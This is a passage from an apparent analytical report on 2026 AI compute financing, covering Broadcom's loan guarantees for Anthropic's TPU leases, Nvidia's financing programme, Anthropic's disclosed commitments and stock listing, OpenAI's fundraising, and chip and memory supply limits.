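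Broadcom guarantees 72.5% of what Anthropic still owes on the lease. The guaranteed amount, $43.5 billion, is exactly 72.5% of $60 billion, so the lease balance may peak at about $60 billion, with the other $3 billion of the $63 billion total paying for something besides the racks. The guarantee covers 69% of the full $63 billion.

Lenders had probably not committed the whole $63 billion in October. Blackstone's funds agreed to provide $9 billion of the junior debt, and the plan was to offer the rest to other investors over the following months. If nobody else had signed in October, firm commitments came to about $52.5 billion.

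The chips also cost more. North Star costs $40 billion to $42 billion per gigawatt, at least 16% more than Big Sky, which cost at most $34.5 billion. Broadcom is therefore guaranteeing roughly $29 billion per gigawatt, about as much as before, even though it guarantees a smaller share of the loan. Junior lenders are covering the increase and are due to provide at least $12 billion per gigawatt, up from at most $4.5 billion in June.

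Lenders are also charging more. Blackstone's return will exceed the 10% interest rate once discounts and fees are included, while borrowers with similar ratings pay about 7% in the public bond market. KBRA rated Anthropic one step below investment grade in June, and Mint reports that the junior debt was likely to get a similar rating. Part of the extra return may compensate investors for waiting, since they may be unable to trade the debt until the vehicle draws the money in 2027.

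Even if the senior lenders had accepted June's 5.75%, the larger and costlier junior tranche would have raised the average interest rate from about 6.1% to 7.1%. That would have added about $0.6 billion to the first year's interest on the $63 billion loan. Repaying the loan over five years takes at least $15 billion a year, so the increase would not by itself have made the chips unaffordable.

### How Broadcom kept the banks in

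Broadcom was already looking for the money when Epoch AI published its study. On 21 August, *Broadcom seeks $60bn of debt for Anthropic's chips* (Dina, 2026) reported talks with Apollo and Blackstone. Newsquawk's *Broadcom (AVGO) seeking more than USD 60bln in latest AI debt deal* reported that an early plan might have included $30 billion of junior debt, with Broadcom guaranteeing only part of the senior debt. Under that plan, Broadcom would have guaranteed less than half of the loan. By October the junior part had shrunk to about $18 billion, and the guarantee was large enough to cover essentially all the senior debt. Apollo, which had led the June loan, was not among the four firms that Broadcom named in October.

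Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, spent almost two months seeking more than $40 billion from banks. In the final weeks, some banks began to doubt that the return justified the risk, as interest rates rose and AI companies' debt fell in price. Some considered leaving the deal, according to wallstreetONLINE's *Broadcom bürgt für Anthropic*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. Tan called the banks the weekend before the announcement and agreed to higher interest rates.

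Tan also made a concession on the guarantee, but summaries of the Journal's report differ about what it was. According to wallstreetONLINE, he extended the guarantee; ot.gr says he made its terms clearer, and ServerNews' *Broadcom договорилась с банками о кредитах на $63 млрд* mentions additional assurances. In any case, the banks did not consider Anthropic's promise to pay enough.

Tan said in the announcement that the deal "validates that there is capital available to finance such growth", according to Asianet Newsable's *Broadcom Partners With Wall Street Bigwigs To Forge $63B Deal*. The same month, he named capital as Broadcom's biggest future constraint. Both statements are reasonable, because the banks did lend, but only after Broadcom had improved its offer.

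There is no sign that the negotiations delayed any chips, because deliveries start only in 2027. Anthropic had also committed to this rent before the deal. According to Observer's *Why Blackstone's President Jon Gray Compares A.I. Chips to Airplanes* (2026), North Star transferred part of an existing obligation and left Anthropic's rent unchanged. Tan had a strong reason to make concessions, because without the banks Broadcom would probably have had to find another way to pay for racks it had already promised to supply.

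The banks plan to sell about $22 billion of their loans as investment-grade bonds after the chips arrive later in 2027. They have promised to cap the interest rate that the vehicle pays. If market rates rise above the cap, the banks will have to sell the loans at a loss or keep them, and keeping them would limit new lending. For example, if the cap were 6% and buyers wanted 7% for a five-year loan repaid in equal yearly instalments, the banks would receive about 97 cents on the dollar and lose almost $0.6 billion on $22 billion of loans.

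They had reason to worry about resale, because ot.gr reports that part of the Big Sky debt remains hard to sell to investors. Quartz had put outside investors' share of that loan at about half, which would have left roughly $17 billion with the original backers.

The design of the June loan may be partly to blame. Its investors pay in instalments, so they cannot trade the debt freely in the early period, according to Világgazdaság's *A SpaceX 44 milliárd dolláros chipügylete mintát adhat az egész AI-iparnak* (2026). That deters bond funds that want to be able to sell quickly. But smaller loans of other kinds were also hard to sell. Morgan Stanley struggled to find buyers for a bond of about $300 million linked to a Lambda data centre in Kansas City, even after raising the yield considerably.

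### What Broadcom would pay after a default

If Anthropic stops paying and the vehicle sells the racks, Broadcom owes 72.5% of the outstanding lease balance, minus the sale price. Suppose Anthropic still owes $50 billion and the racks sell for $20 billion:

- Guaranteed amount: 72.5% × $50 billion = $36.25 billion
- Broadcom pays: $36.25 billion − $20 billion = $16.25 billion

If the senior debt is also 72.5% of the balance, the senior lenders recover everything and the junior lenders lose all $13.75 billion. Broadcom can instead take over the lease or, under certain conditions, have the racks sold back to the original seller at a fixed price.

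In North Star, Broadcom pays only if the racks sell for less than 72.5% of the outstanding balance, compared with 87% in Big Sky. The table shows what Broadcom would owe if Anthropic defaulted at the start of each lease, with $34.5 billion outstanding on Big Sky and $60 billion on North Star.

| Racks sell for | Broadcom pays on Big Sky | Broadcom pays on North Star |
|---|---|---|
| 75% of the balance | $4.1bn | $0 |
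| 40% of the balance | $16.2bn | $19.5bn |
| Nothing | $29bn | About $43bn |

The larger junior tranche protects Broadcom from a moderate fall in chip prices. In a crash, Broadcom would pay more on North Star because the loan is larger. It might also have to pay on both loans at once, since they depend on the same customer.

The two guarantees could cost Broadcom up to $72 billion, about 1.7 years of its operating cash flow at the spring 2026 rate. The real maximum should be lower, because Anthropic will have repaid part of Big Sky before the last North Star racks arrive. Moody's considers Broadcom one of the strongest large technology companies, but warned that Broadcom's risk would grow if it made several such deals in a short period.

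### Notes to pay the rent

Broadcom has also agreed to support Anthropic before any default. Under a March 2026 deal, Anthropic can raise up to $42 billion by selling convertible notes to Broadcom or to a financing partner that Broadcom chooses. It can use the money only for lease payments on computing capacity. Anthropic had issued none of these notes by early August, according to Dünya's *Broadcom çipi satacak, finansmanını da sağlayacak*, and did not expect to sell any before its stock market listing.

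CNA reports that the facility could pay for about a third of a five-year, $125.2 billion commitment to lease TPUs. That is roughly 20 months of rent. If its sales fell for a year, Anthropic could keep paying the chip lenders with Broadcom's money while it tried to recover.

This would be expensive. The notes normally carry 9% interest, but the rate rises to 13% if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, which is when it is most likely to need the money. On the full $42 billion, the higher rate would add almost $1.7 billion a year. Broadcom could then also convert the notes into shares at 85% of the market price, so $100 of debt would buy about $118 of shares and existing shareholders would own less of the company.

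Anthropic might also lose access. It warned in its prospectus that certain defaults could make much of its lease debt due immediately and limit its use of the notes to pay that debt. In April it had to put cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit, and it may have to add more.

The notes help protect the chip lenders against a temporary problem, but they increase the amount Broadcom has at stake. Each rent payment made this way reduces what Broadcom might owe under its guarantees and leaves it instead with a claim on a struggling Anthropic. If Anthropic borrowed heavily and then failed anyway, Broadcom could lose money on both the notes and the racks.

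### Nvidia's $500 billion programme

Nvidia, Broadcom's main competitor, was trying to arrange similar loans for its own customers. It had been talking for months with Goldman Sachs, Blackstone and Apollo when Broadcom announced the June deal. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, was furious at the slow progress and pushed for something bigger, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. Huang's original idea was a $1 trillion partnership.

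By then investors were worried about how much Nvidia was already promising. In late July the press reported that Nvidia might backstop as much as $250 billion for OpenAI's use of a data centre in Ohio. Nvidia's market value fell by about $250 billion the next day, and the company later halved its initial commitment. The yearly cost of insuring $10 million of its debt against default reached $82,000, about twice the earlier level, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's Show Of Financial Force Soothes Credit Markets*. Investors objected to the guarantees even though Nvidia could easily have paid its debts.

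Nvidia announced the $500 billion programme with its six financial partners on 10 August. The National reported that outside investors would provide all the money and that Nvidia would support "up to 25 per cent of an opportunity". The cost of insuring Nvidia's debt fell the next day.

*NVIDIA Rallies $500 Billion Wall Street Alliance To Fuel AI Expansion* (Lilly, 2026) noted at the time that the agreements were non-binding. According to the Journal, the memorandum was a few pages long. It set a fundraising target, described the intended customers and stated that Nvidia would consider backstops case by case. None of the six firms had to raise any money. A person familiar with the plan told The National that deals would start reaching the market within months, but by 19 November the programme had provided no money. People involved did not expect to complete the first deal before 2027.

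The main dispute was over the 25% ceiling on Nvidia's residual value guarantee, which lenders wanted raised as the market for AI debt worsened. Their objection makes sense if Nvidia's promise works like Broadcom's. With $50 billion outstanding, a 25% guarantee would then ensure only that lenders recover at least $12.5 billion from the chips. If the chips sold for $20 billion, Nvidia would owe nothing and the lenders would lose $30 billion. A promise to absorb the first losses, up to 25% of the debt, would protect them much better, because Nvidia would pay $12.5 billion of that loss.

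Raising the ceiling would be expensive for Nvidia. Guaranteeing 25% of $500 billion of loans comes to $125 billion, while guaranteeing 70%, as Broadcom did for North Star, would come to $350 billion. Nvidia has become more cautious since August. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, who was sceptical of the guarantees, became interim chief executive in November, replacing Huang. She told investors that Nvidia was "rigorously evaluating future investments, commitments and guarantees".

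### Are guarantees the scarce resource?

If lenders have plenty of money but lend only with a strong company's guarantee, the growth of compute depends on how much suppliers can guarantee. The two programmes offer some support for this view. Broadcom offered a large guarantee and got its loan, while Nvidia offered a smaller one and had raised nothing three months later. Apollo's chief executive, Marc Rowan, said that without guarantors, "access to capital for a large number of neoclouds is going to disappear".

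Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also builds AI data centres, said debt markets had completely dried up for neoclouds with no other source of income, according to ServerNews' *Apollo и Goldman Sachs возглавили сделку по финансированию закупки ускорителей NVIDIA*. Musk thought about 200 of them might fail. His account overstates the problem for the market as a whole, since CoreWeave could still borrow against its chips, but smaller neoclouds have fewer alternatives.

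At $29 billion per gigawatt, the 5 GW of chips that Broadcom plans to deliver to Anthropic in 2027 would need about $145 billion of guarantees, and North Star provides only $43 billion. Each new guarantee also makes the guarantor's earlier ones slightly less reliable. UA.News reports that Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh has pointed out that supplier guarantees may make individual loans safer while concentrating risk in the wider financial system.

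The best evidence against this view is the $44 billion financing that Apollo and Goldman Sachs announced on 20 November for Nvidia chips that SpaceX will lease. Investors wanted more debt than was on offer, so the two firms increased the deal, according to CNA's *Apollo, Goldman lead $44 billion SpaceX GPU debt financing*. About $32 billion of the financing was in bonds. Moody's and KBRA rated the main tranches A3 and A-, and Moody's said the lenders depended on a single company, SpaceX. *SpaceX Anleihe* (2026), which describes the terms in detail, mentions no guarantee from Nvidia.

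SpaceX already had investment-grade ratings and earns money from rockets and satellites, so its own promise could serve the same purpose as Broadcom's does for Anthropic. The deal was also easier for bond funds to buy because investors paid in full at the start and could trade the bonds immediately. A separate account holds their money in safe assets such as US Treasury bills until the chips arrive. These terms made the pool of possible buyers much larger, since the market for American investment-grade corporate bonds is worth about $8.3 trillion.

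Borrowing without a guarantor was costly, however. The largest tranche pays 8.259%, about 2.3 percentage points more than the average American investment-grade bond. Analysts at CreditSights thought the sellers had deliberately set a high rate to attract traditional bond investors to an unfamiliar type of debt.

Investors have also become willing to lend Anthropic more without a guarantee. They bought $4.5 billion of unguaranteed debt in June, and Blackstone alone agreed to provide twice that in October. Some lenders had turned down the June debt because Anthropic would not show them detailed accounts, according to Semafor's *Anthropic resists sharing financial info with lenders, sources say*. The accounts are now public, which may help sell the rest of North Star's junior debt.

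Blackstone's president, Jon Gray, thinks lenders will need less protection once they learn to value used chips. On an earnings call in October, he compared the chips to the aircraft of Spirit Airlines, which cancelled all its flights in May. By November another airline had received one of Spirit's planes. Gray said some insurers were considering swapping a technology company's bonds for higher-yielding debt secured on equipment leased to the same company, which gives them a claim on the hardware.

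$9 billion of Gray's clients' money depends on this argument, which is stronger for some chips than for others. Aircraft stay in service for decades and have many possible operators. Andrew Giudici of KBRA considers TPUs harder to lease to a new customer than Nvidia's chips. If he is right, Nvidia's lenders should eventually accept smaller guarantees than Broadcom's do, though they had not done so by November.

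Suppliers can also offer more guarantees, because they use them to win business. Gil Luria of the investment bank D.A. Davidson thinks Broadcom has to offer guarantees to compete with Nvidia. Google can afford to guarantee TPUs as well as buildings if it wants Anthropic to keep buying TPUs.

Guarantees therefore look scarce for companies with weak credit, including most neoclouds, and Anthropic still depends on them for most of its chip debt. But lenders want a reliable promise to pay, and Anthropic may soon be able to make one itself. KBRA's rating is one step below investment grade. Tony Trzcinka of Impax Asset Management told Reuters that Anthropic's balance sheet would support an investment-grade rating at its current level of debt, though he had doubts about its future commitments and short history, The Business Times reports. If Anthropic had to pay SpaceX's rate of 8.26% on $43.5 billion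 of senior debt, instead of the 5.75% that Broadcom's guarantee helped secure in June, it would owe about $1.1 billion more in interest in the first year.

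## October to December 2026: Anthropic's accounts and stock market listing

Lenders can rely on Anthropic's own promise to pay only if it earns enough to meet its existing commitments. Until autumn 2026, outsiders had only scattered figures for how much it earned and how much it had committed to pay. Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October, added third-quarter results on 2 November and updated the figures for its commitments on 10 November, nine days before its shares began trading.

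Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.56 billion in the second quarter to $16.96 billion in the third, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. It made an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before. Its net loss of $23.3 billion is a poor guide to its ability to pay, because the shares it would owe to holders of its convertible notes become more valuable as the company does, and it must record the increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company. Over the first nine months of 2026, such accounting changes made up about $94.3 billion of a $104 billion net loss, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

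### Why the reported commitments range from $518 billion to $901 billion

At the end of 2025, Anthropic had $54.6 billion in non-cancellable commitments for hosting and computing. By early 2026 its long-term commitments exceeded $417 billion, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Four larger totals then appeared in the press within six weeks.

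| Date | Total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September | $518bn | Deals with six partners, from a confidential draft |
| 26 October | Up to $807bn | Journalists' sum of the deals named in the public prospectus |
| 2 November | $895.4bn | Anthropic's own total |
| 10 November | $900.9bn | Anthropic's own total, updated |

The $518 billion is the sum of Anthropic's deals with Broadcom, Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AMD and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. The figure comes from *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters report published by CNA.

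The public prospectus named more deals but left the total blank, so journalists added up the contracts. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) gives the New York Times' total of up to $807 billion, $289 billion more than the previous tally. Most of the increase came from about $86 billion for Nvidia chips from two smaller cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda, and up to $150 billion for Google chips due between 2028 and 2031. The SpaceX and Microsoft contracts had also grown. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cautions against treating the total as a fixed liability, because it mixes minimums, maximums and estimates.

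Anthropic's own total leaves out the future Google chips and a deal of more than $20 billion with AMD, because neither has a fixed dollar commitment, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. Without them, the journalists' tally would be about $637 billion, so roughly $250 billion of Anthropic's total must come from contracts the tally missed, probably including data centre leases and memory chips. If Anthropic also makes the Google and AMD purchases, it will spend more than $1 trillion.

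### What Anthropic must pay, and when

The $900.9 billion runs to 2045, and half of it falls due after 2030.

| Period | Due | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7bn | $71bn |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9bn | $117bn |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3bn | $30bn |

Payments are largest from late 2027 to 2030, when they average almost one and a half times Anthropic's run-rate revenue of $81 billion at the end of October 2026.

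Anthropic could not avoid most of these payments if its plans changed. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Founders Pocket $2B* lists commitments of $161.2 billion to Broadcom, and at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $47.2 billion to Microsoft. These total about $440 billion. Anthropic owes the three cloud companies their minimums whether or not it uses the capacity, and it can cancel the Broadcom leases only after a default.

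Another $213.8 billion is much less certain. According to the prospectus, as quoted in *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), this figure covers arrangements that either can be terminated or depend on conditions, such as a supplier obtaining finance, buildings or regulatory approval. Only $4.3 billion of it falls due by September 2027.

Anthropic can leave the SpaceX contract from early 2027. The contract seems to fall mostly outside the $213.8 billion, because it will cost more than $4.3 billion every two months at full delivery. Anthropic may therefore have more freedom to cut spending than one would infer from the $213.8 billion.

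### Can Anthropic afford it?

At the end of September Anthropic had $95.6 billion in cash, $36.3 billion in short-term investments and a $14.8 billion bank credit line. UA.News puts the total at $146.6 billion, about twice what Anthropic owes in the following year. The stock market listing in November raised Anthropic's cash to about $230 billion, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026).

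A rough calculation suggests how far this money would go if Anthropic's sales stopped growing:

- Commitments to the end of 2030: $451.6 billion
- Less cash after the listing: $230 billion
- Left to pay from sales: about $222 billion, or $52 billion a year

In the third quarter, Anthropic's costs other than compute came to about a third of revenue, excluding a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. With sales of $81 billion a year, that would leave about $54 billion for compute. Anthropic could therefore barely meet its commitments to the end of 2030 without any growth, but it would use up all its cash and could not order any more compute.

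Anthropic could meet its spending commitments with slower growth than Michael Burry, an investor known for his scepticism about AI, thinks it needs. He calculated that revenue would have to grow at least 11.6% a month through 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *How Will Anthropic Fund Its Massive $900B Spending Commitment*. From $81 billion at the end of October, that would take run-rate revenue to about $380 billion by the end of 2027, more than three times the average yearly payment due from then to 2030. Anthropic might need that much growth to justify its share price.

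The greater danger is that sales fall. Customers had signed contracts for only $13.8 billion of future revenue by September, and many can cut their spending at any time. Five customers provided about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic also estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in that period came from customers who had violated its usage policy, and it could lose some of that revenue by enforcing the policy. If sales fell by half and other costs fell in proportion, Anthropic would be about $25 billion a year short of its commitments even after spending all its cash.

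Sales grew by $5.4 billion in the third quarter, less than the $6.8 billion added in the second, but run-rate revenue rose by $10 billion in October.

### When suppliers cannot borrow

Anthropic might not receive all the compute it has ordered, even if it can pay for it. On 2 November it added a warning to its prospectus that some suppliers depend on outside finance or credit support to buy chips and build capacity, and that without this support "contracted capacity may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered".

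Nscale, for example, has promised only its "best efforts" to obtain finance for a contract worth up to $44.6 billion. Either side can end $34.9 billion of Lambda's $41.3 billion contract if Lambda does not secure the lease on a data centre in time. If these suppliers failed to borrow, Anthropic would keep its money but not get the chips.

Anthropic's cash helps reassure lenders that it will pay, but does little to reduce their larger concern, which is whether Nscale or Lambda can deliver. The terms that protect Anthropic can even make lending harder. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic owes Nscale nothing until Nscale delivers capacity, and it can leave if Nscale misses certain delivery targets. Nscale's lenders therefore bear the risk of delay, and the autumn sell-off had made investors especially wary of cancellable contracts.

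Anthropic cannot easily replace these suppliers with financially stronger ones. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast*, which summarises the Wall Street Journal, reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft increasingly see Anthropic as a competitor and have been unwilling to supply all the capacity it needs. Anthropic has to get the rest elsewhere, partly from companies with weaker credit.

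Anthropic could help those companies by paying in advance, guaranteeing their loans or buying the chips itself. After the listing, it has enough cash to do this for some projects. But it would bear risks that its present contracts leave with the suppliers, and could lose money as well as compute if a supplier failed.

The conditional $213.8 billion is about 24% of Anthropic's total commitments. Nearly all of it falls due after September 2027, so trouble among suppliers would probably have little effect on Anthropic's compute in the next year and a much larger one in 2028.

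### $5 billion of short-notice compute

In the third quarter of 2026, demand exceeded the capacity Anthropic had booked 12 to 18 months in advance, so it bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term contracts, about half of its compute bill for the quarter. Anthropic told investors that short-term capacity costs "significantly more" than comparable capacity under its long-term contracts.

Compute spending rose 77% from the second quarter while revenue rose 47%. For each dollar of revenue, Anthropic spent 58 cents on compute, up from 48 cents. It has not disclosed how much extra it paid for the short-term capacity, but a premium of about 50% would be enough to explain the whole increase. The premium may have been higher, since Anthropic also said its underlying efficiency improved during the quarter.

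The supplier was probably SpaceX. Cape Fear Advisors reports that SpaceX earned $5.03 billion in the quarter from a customer it did not name, and that Bloomberg identified the customer as Anthropic.

These purchases support Epoch AI's conclusion for 2026. Anthropic began and ended the quarter with about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it had the money for more compute. But not enough working capacity was available at its usual price, and it could get more only by paying extra.

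But the shortage also reflects decisions Anthropic made when it was much smaller. At its usual lead time, it would have booked capacity for that quarter between early 2025 and September 2025, and its revenue in the first half of that year was only $1.16 billion. It may have ordered too little because it did not foresee the demand, or because it could not have financed a much larger order. The accounts do not show which explanation is right, but if financing was the constraint, a lack of finance in 2025 contributed to the lack of chips in 2026.

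Anthropic plans to replace short-term compute with cheaper capacity as its own data centres open. But from early 2027 SpaceX can give notice too, so one of its two agreements with Anthropic could end by early April and the other by the end of May. At full delivery the two agreements will cost about $37 billion a year, nearly as much as Anthropic's total annualised compute spending in the third quarter. If SpaceX found a customer willing to pay more, Anthropic could lose that capacity months before much of its replacement was ready.

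### The danger of buying too little or too much

Six days before the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told investors at JPMorgan that compute was "the deepest business dilemma that the company faces". He said that ordering too much could overextend the company financially, as he had warned before, while ordering too little would leave it unable to serve its customers or develop new technology (Ghaffary and Forgash, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls computing power deepest business dilemma*).

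Suppose a lab expects $200 billion of revenue next year and needs $100 billion of compute to earn it. Its other costs are a third of revenue.

| Compute ordered | Demand | Revenue | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100bn | $200bn | $200bn | $33bn profit |
| $50bn | $200bn | $100bn | $17bn profit |
| $100bn | $100bn | $100bn | $33bn loss |

A lab that orders too little compute loses half its profit and may lose customers to competitors, while one that orders too much takes a large loss, which may continue if the contracts last five years. If that risk leads a lab to order less than lenders would finance, its caution limits its compute, and cheaper loans help only by making mistakes less expensive.

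Anthropic's plans for the next year show little sign of this. It spent roughly $22 billion on compute in the year to September 2026, assuming about $3 billion in the last quarter of 2025. The $70.7 billion already due in the following year is more than three times as much, not far below the fourfold growth Epoch AI estimated.

Anthropic's commitments for later years grow much more slowly. Another fourfold increase would take spending to nearly $300 billion in the year to September 2028, while existing commitments for late 2027 to 2030 average $117 billion a year. Anthropic still has time to order more, because at its usual lead time it will make most of its decisions about 2028 in late 2026 and 2027.

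Amodei said that high profit margins and a large cash reserve make the bet less risky. Anthropic can also decide in stages. Under an arrangement it calls Anthropic Direct, it secures data centre space early and orders the chips once it is surer of its needs. Since chips cost far more than buildings, this lets it delay committing most of the money. The arrangement works only if Anthropic can still get chips, and loans to pay for them, later.

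### The listing

Amodei also said that securing compute was one of the main reasons for going public. Anthropic first offered its shares at $70 to $78, but raised the price to $83 after investors ordered about six times the number available.

The sale of 980 million shares brought in $81.3 billion. The banks running the sale then used their option to buy more shares, which raised the total to $93.5 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*. Including a separate $26 billion private sale, Anthropic and its selling shareholders raised $119.5 billion, Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*. The seven founders received nearly $2 billion for some of their own shares.

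The buyers in the private sale were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). All of them supply chips or computing capacity, so this is another example of the circular financing that worried the Bank of England. But the other $93.5 billion came from the share offering, which alone was almost twice the debt in Epoch AI's study.

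Anthropic raised this money in a falling market, weeks after lenders had grown wary of many AI borrowers. Its shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed that day at $97.17. The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026) values the company at about $1.27 trillion at the closing price, or $1.75 trillion including shares it may have to issue later, which is why press reports of its value differed so much.

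Anthropic's share price fell to $73.85 on 25 November, then recovered to a record within days, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. *Anthropic Aktie* (2026) gives a closing price of $126.00 on 4 December. More existing shareholders will be free to sell from 15 December, according to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Climb 4.1%*.

These swings do not affect the cash Anthropic has already raised, but they show how quickly the cost of raising more could change. To raise another $50 billion, Anthropic would have to issue about 680 million shares at the November low, compared with about 400 million at the 4 December price.

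Anthropic has indicated that it probably will not sell more shares in the foreseeable future, partly because a public company can borrow more easily. Amodei told CNBC that he hopes for an investment-grade rating and would like to use debt "at some point in the future".

### OpenAI's harder fundraising

OpenAI was having much more trouble raising money than Anthropic. In September it wanted to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), which draws on the Financial Times, reports that by 1 December OpenAI had cut the target to $20 billion and the valuation to $1.25 trillion, extended the deadline and still not completed the deal. OpenAI also postponed its stock market listing from 2026 to the first half of 2027.

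OpenAI's losses help explain the difference. Its operating loss in its latest quarter was about $13.5 billion, against Anthropic's $567 million. At OpenAI's rate, $20 billion would cover the loss for about four and a half months. The cash would last somewhat longer, because part of the loss is staff pay in shares. On 4 December most AI shares fell on a report that OpenAI had missed its revenue targets, while Anthropic's rose.

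OpenAI still has investors. It had already raised $122 billion in 2026, slightly more than Anthropic raised in its listing, and it forecasts that revenue will grow from $35 billion in 2026 to $105 billion in 2027. It might also complete the new round by accepting a lower valuation. At $1 trillion, investors would get 2% of the company for $20 billion instead of 1.6%. That is a small difference for the existing owners, though a lower price could hurt the later listing.

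OpenAI also plans to borrow, but it has no rating from the main credit agencies. If lenders respond to its losses as shareholders have, it will need financially stronger companies to back its loans or have to order less compute. A lack of financing could then limit OpenAI's growth in 2027 while Anthropic still had cash to spend.

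## 2025 and 2026: chips, power and building time as competing limits

Even a lab with plenty of cash has to wait for chip factories, power plants and buildings. Financing is the immediate limit only if the lab could get more chips, power and building space than it can pay for.

### Why larger projects take longer

In 2025 Epoch AI argued that longer building times would soon slow the growth of compute. A lab can rent a few hundred chips within days, but if it needs a million, it may have to wait for a new data centre, a power plant or even a new chip factory. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of the *lead time*, the time from planning a project to putting it into use.

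| What the lab needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

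By these estimates, each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year. This figure is rough, and the same article also mentions eight months, or possibly only four.

Longer projects slow growth because they delay investors' decisions about the next expansion. Epoch AI assumes that investors are too cautious to pay for a thousandfold expansion all at once, and will instead pay for a tenfold expansion and see what it earns before deciding on the next.

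OpenAI, for example, had about $15 billion worth of compute in mid-2025, and that amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI expected longer lead times to delay this to about 2035. The lead time itself grows by less than two years, because going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is less than two tenfold increases. The total delay is longer because each late stage postpones the stages after it.

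The estimated lead times have been more accurate than the assumption that investors would wait for results. TeraWulf signed its first Lake Mariner lease in August 2025 and expects to start delivering the last building in early 2027, which is within the estimated one to two years. But Broadcom arranged the North Star loan while the racks from the June loan were still arriving, and OpenAI planned to triple its compute spending in 2026. Some builders have also been much faster than Epoch AI estimated, such as Elon Musk's xAI, which finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days.

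### Taking a larger share of the world's chips

A lab's compute can grow faster than the world's chip supply if the lab takes compute from other users. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Even including xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta, the share was probably less than half. The rest ran smaller companies' models, recommendation systems and many other kinds of AI.

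These estimates are tentative. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 GW of data centre power, which Epoch AI converted into the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips. The evidence for Anthropic is thinner and includes an internal OpenAI memo about its rival.

To illustrate how long this room for growth might last, Epoch AI supposes that the two labs start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. The world's total may be growing more slowly, since Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that new capacity was still growing only about 2.5-fold a year in November. The table's first row shows Epoch AI's example, and the other two use slower growth rates.

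| Labs' compute grows | World's compute grows | Share reaches 40% after | Share reaches 80% after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold a year | 3-fold a year | 2.4 years | 4.8 years |
| 4-fold a year | 2.5-fold a year | 1.5 years | 2.9 years |
| 3-fold a year | 2.5-fold a year | 3.8 years | 7.6 years |

In a projection from the end of 2025, the two labs would reach 80% between late 2028 and mid-2033. They would probably run into difficulty sooner, because Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI compute and want much of it for themselves.

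Until then, a lab can buy a larger share of the world's chips, as Anthropic did when its contract with SpaceX gave it hundreds of thousands of existing chips. Afterwards, the labs can grow only as fast as the world adds chips. Epoch AI calculates that for the labs to keep quadrupling their compute, the world would have to more than double its AI investment every year, even though chips keep improving. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, that means more than $2 trillion in 2028 and $4 trillion in 2029. Unless the whole economy accelerated dramatically, the labs' compute would grow more slowly. It would still grow because even constant spending adds better chips every year.

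### Memory sold out through 2029

Anthropic told investors in its draft prospectus that future demand for advanced AI would be "limited principally by the availability of compute", according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. The statement helped justify very large spending commitments, but customers had already run into the shortage. In late March 2026, heavy Claude users reported reaching their five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. These reports suggest that Anthropic did not lack demand, but they do not explain why compute was scarce.

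One reason is a shortage of memory. An AI chip combines processors with *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), which supplies data fast enough to keep them busy. A process called advanced packaging joins the two. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes packaging as the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC then expanded its packaging capacity, and memory became the bottleneck. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* estimated that the packaging shortfall would halve during 2026, from about 20% to 10%.

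In the second half of 2025, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used nearly all the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in their chips, so there were hardly any other buyers left to outbid for more. They used only about 11% of the most advanced processor wafers, so they could still get more of those by outbidding phone and computer makers.

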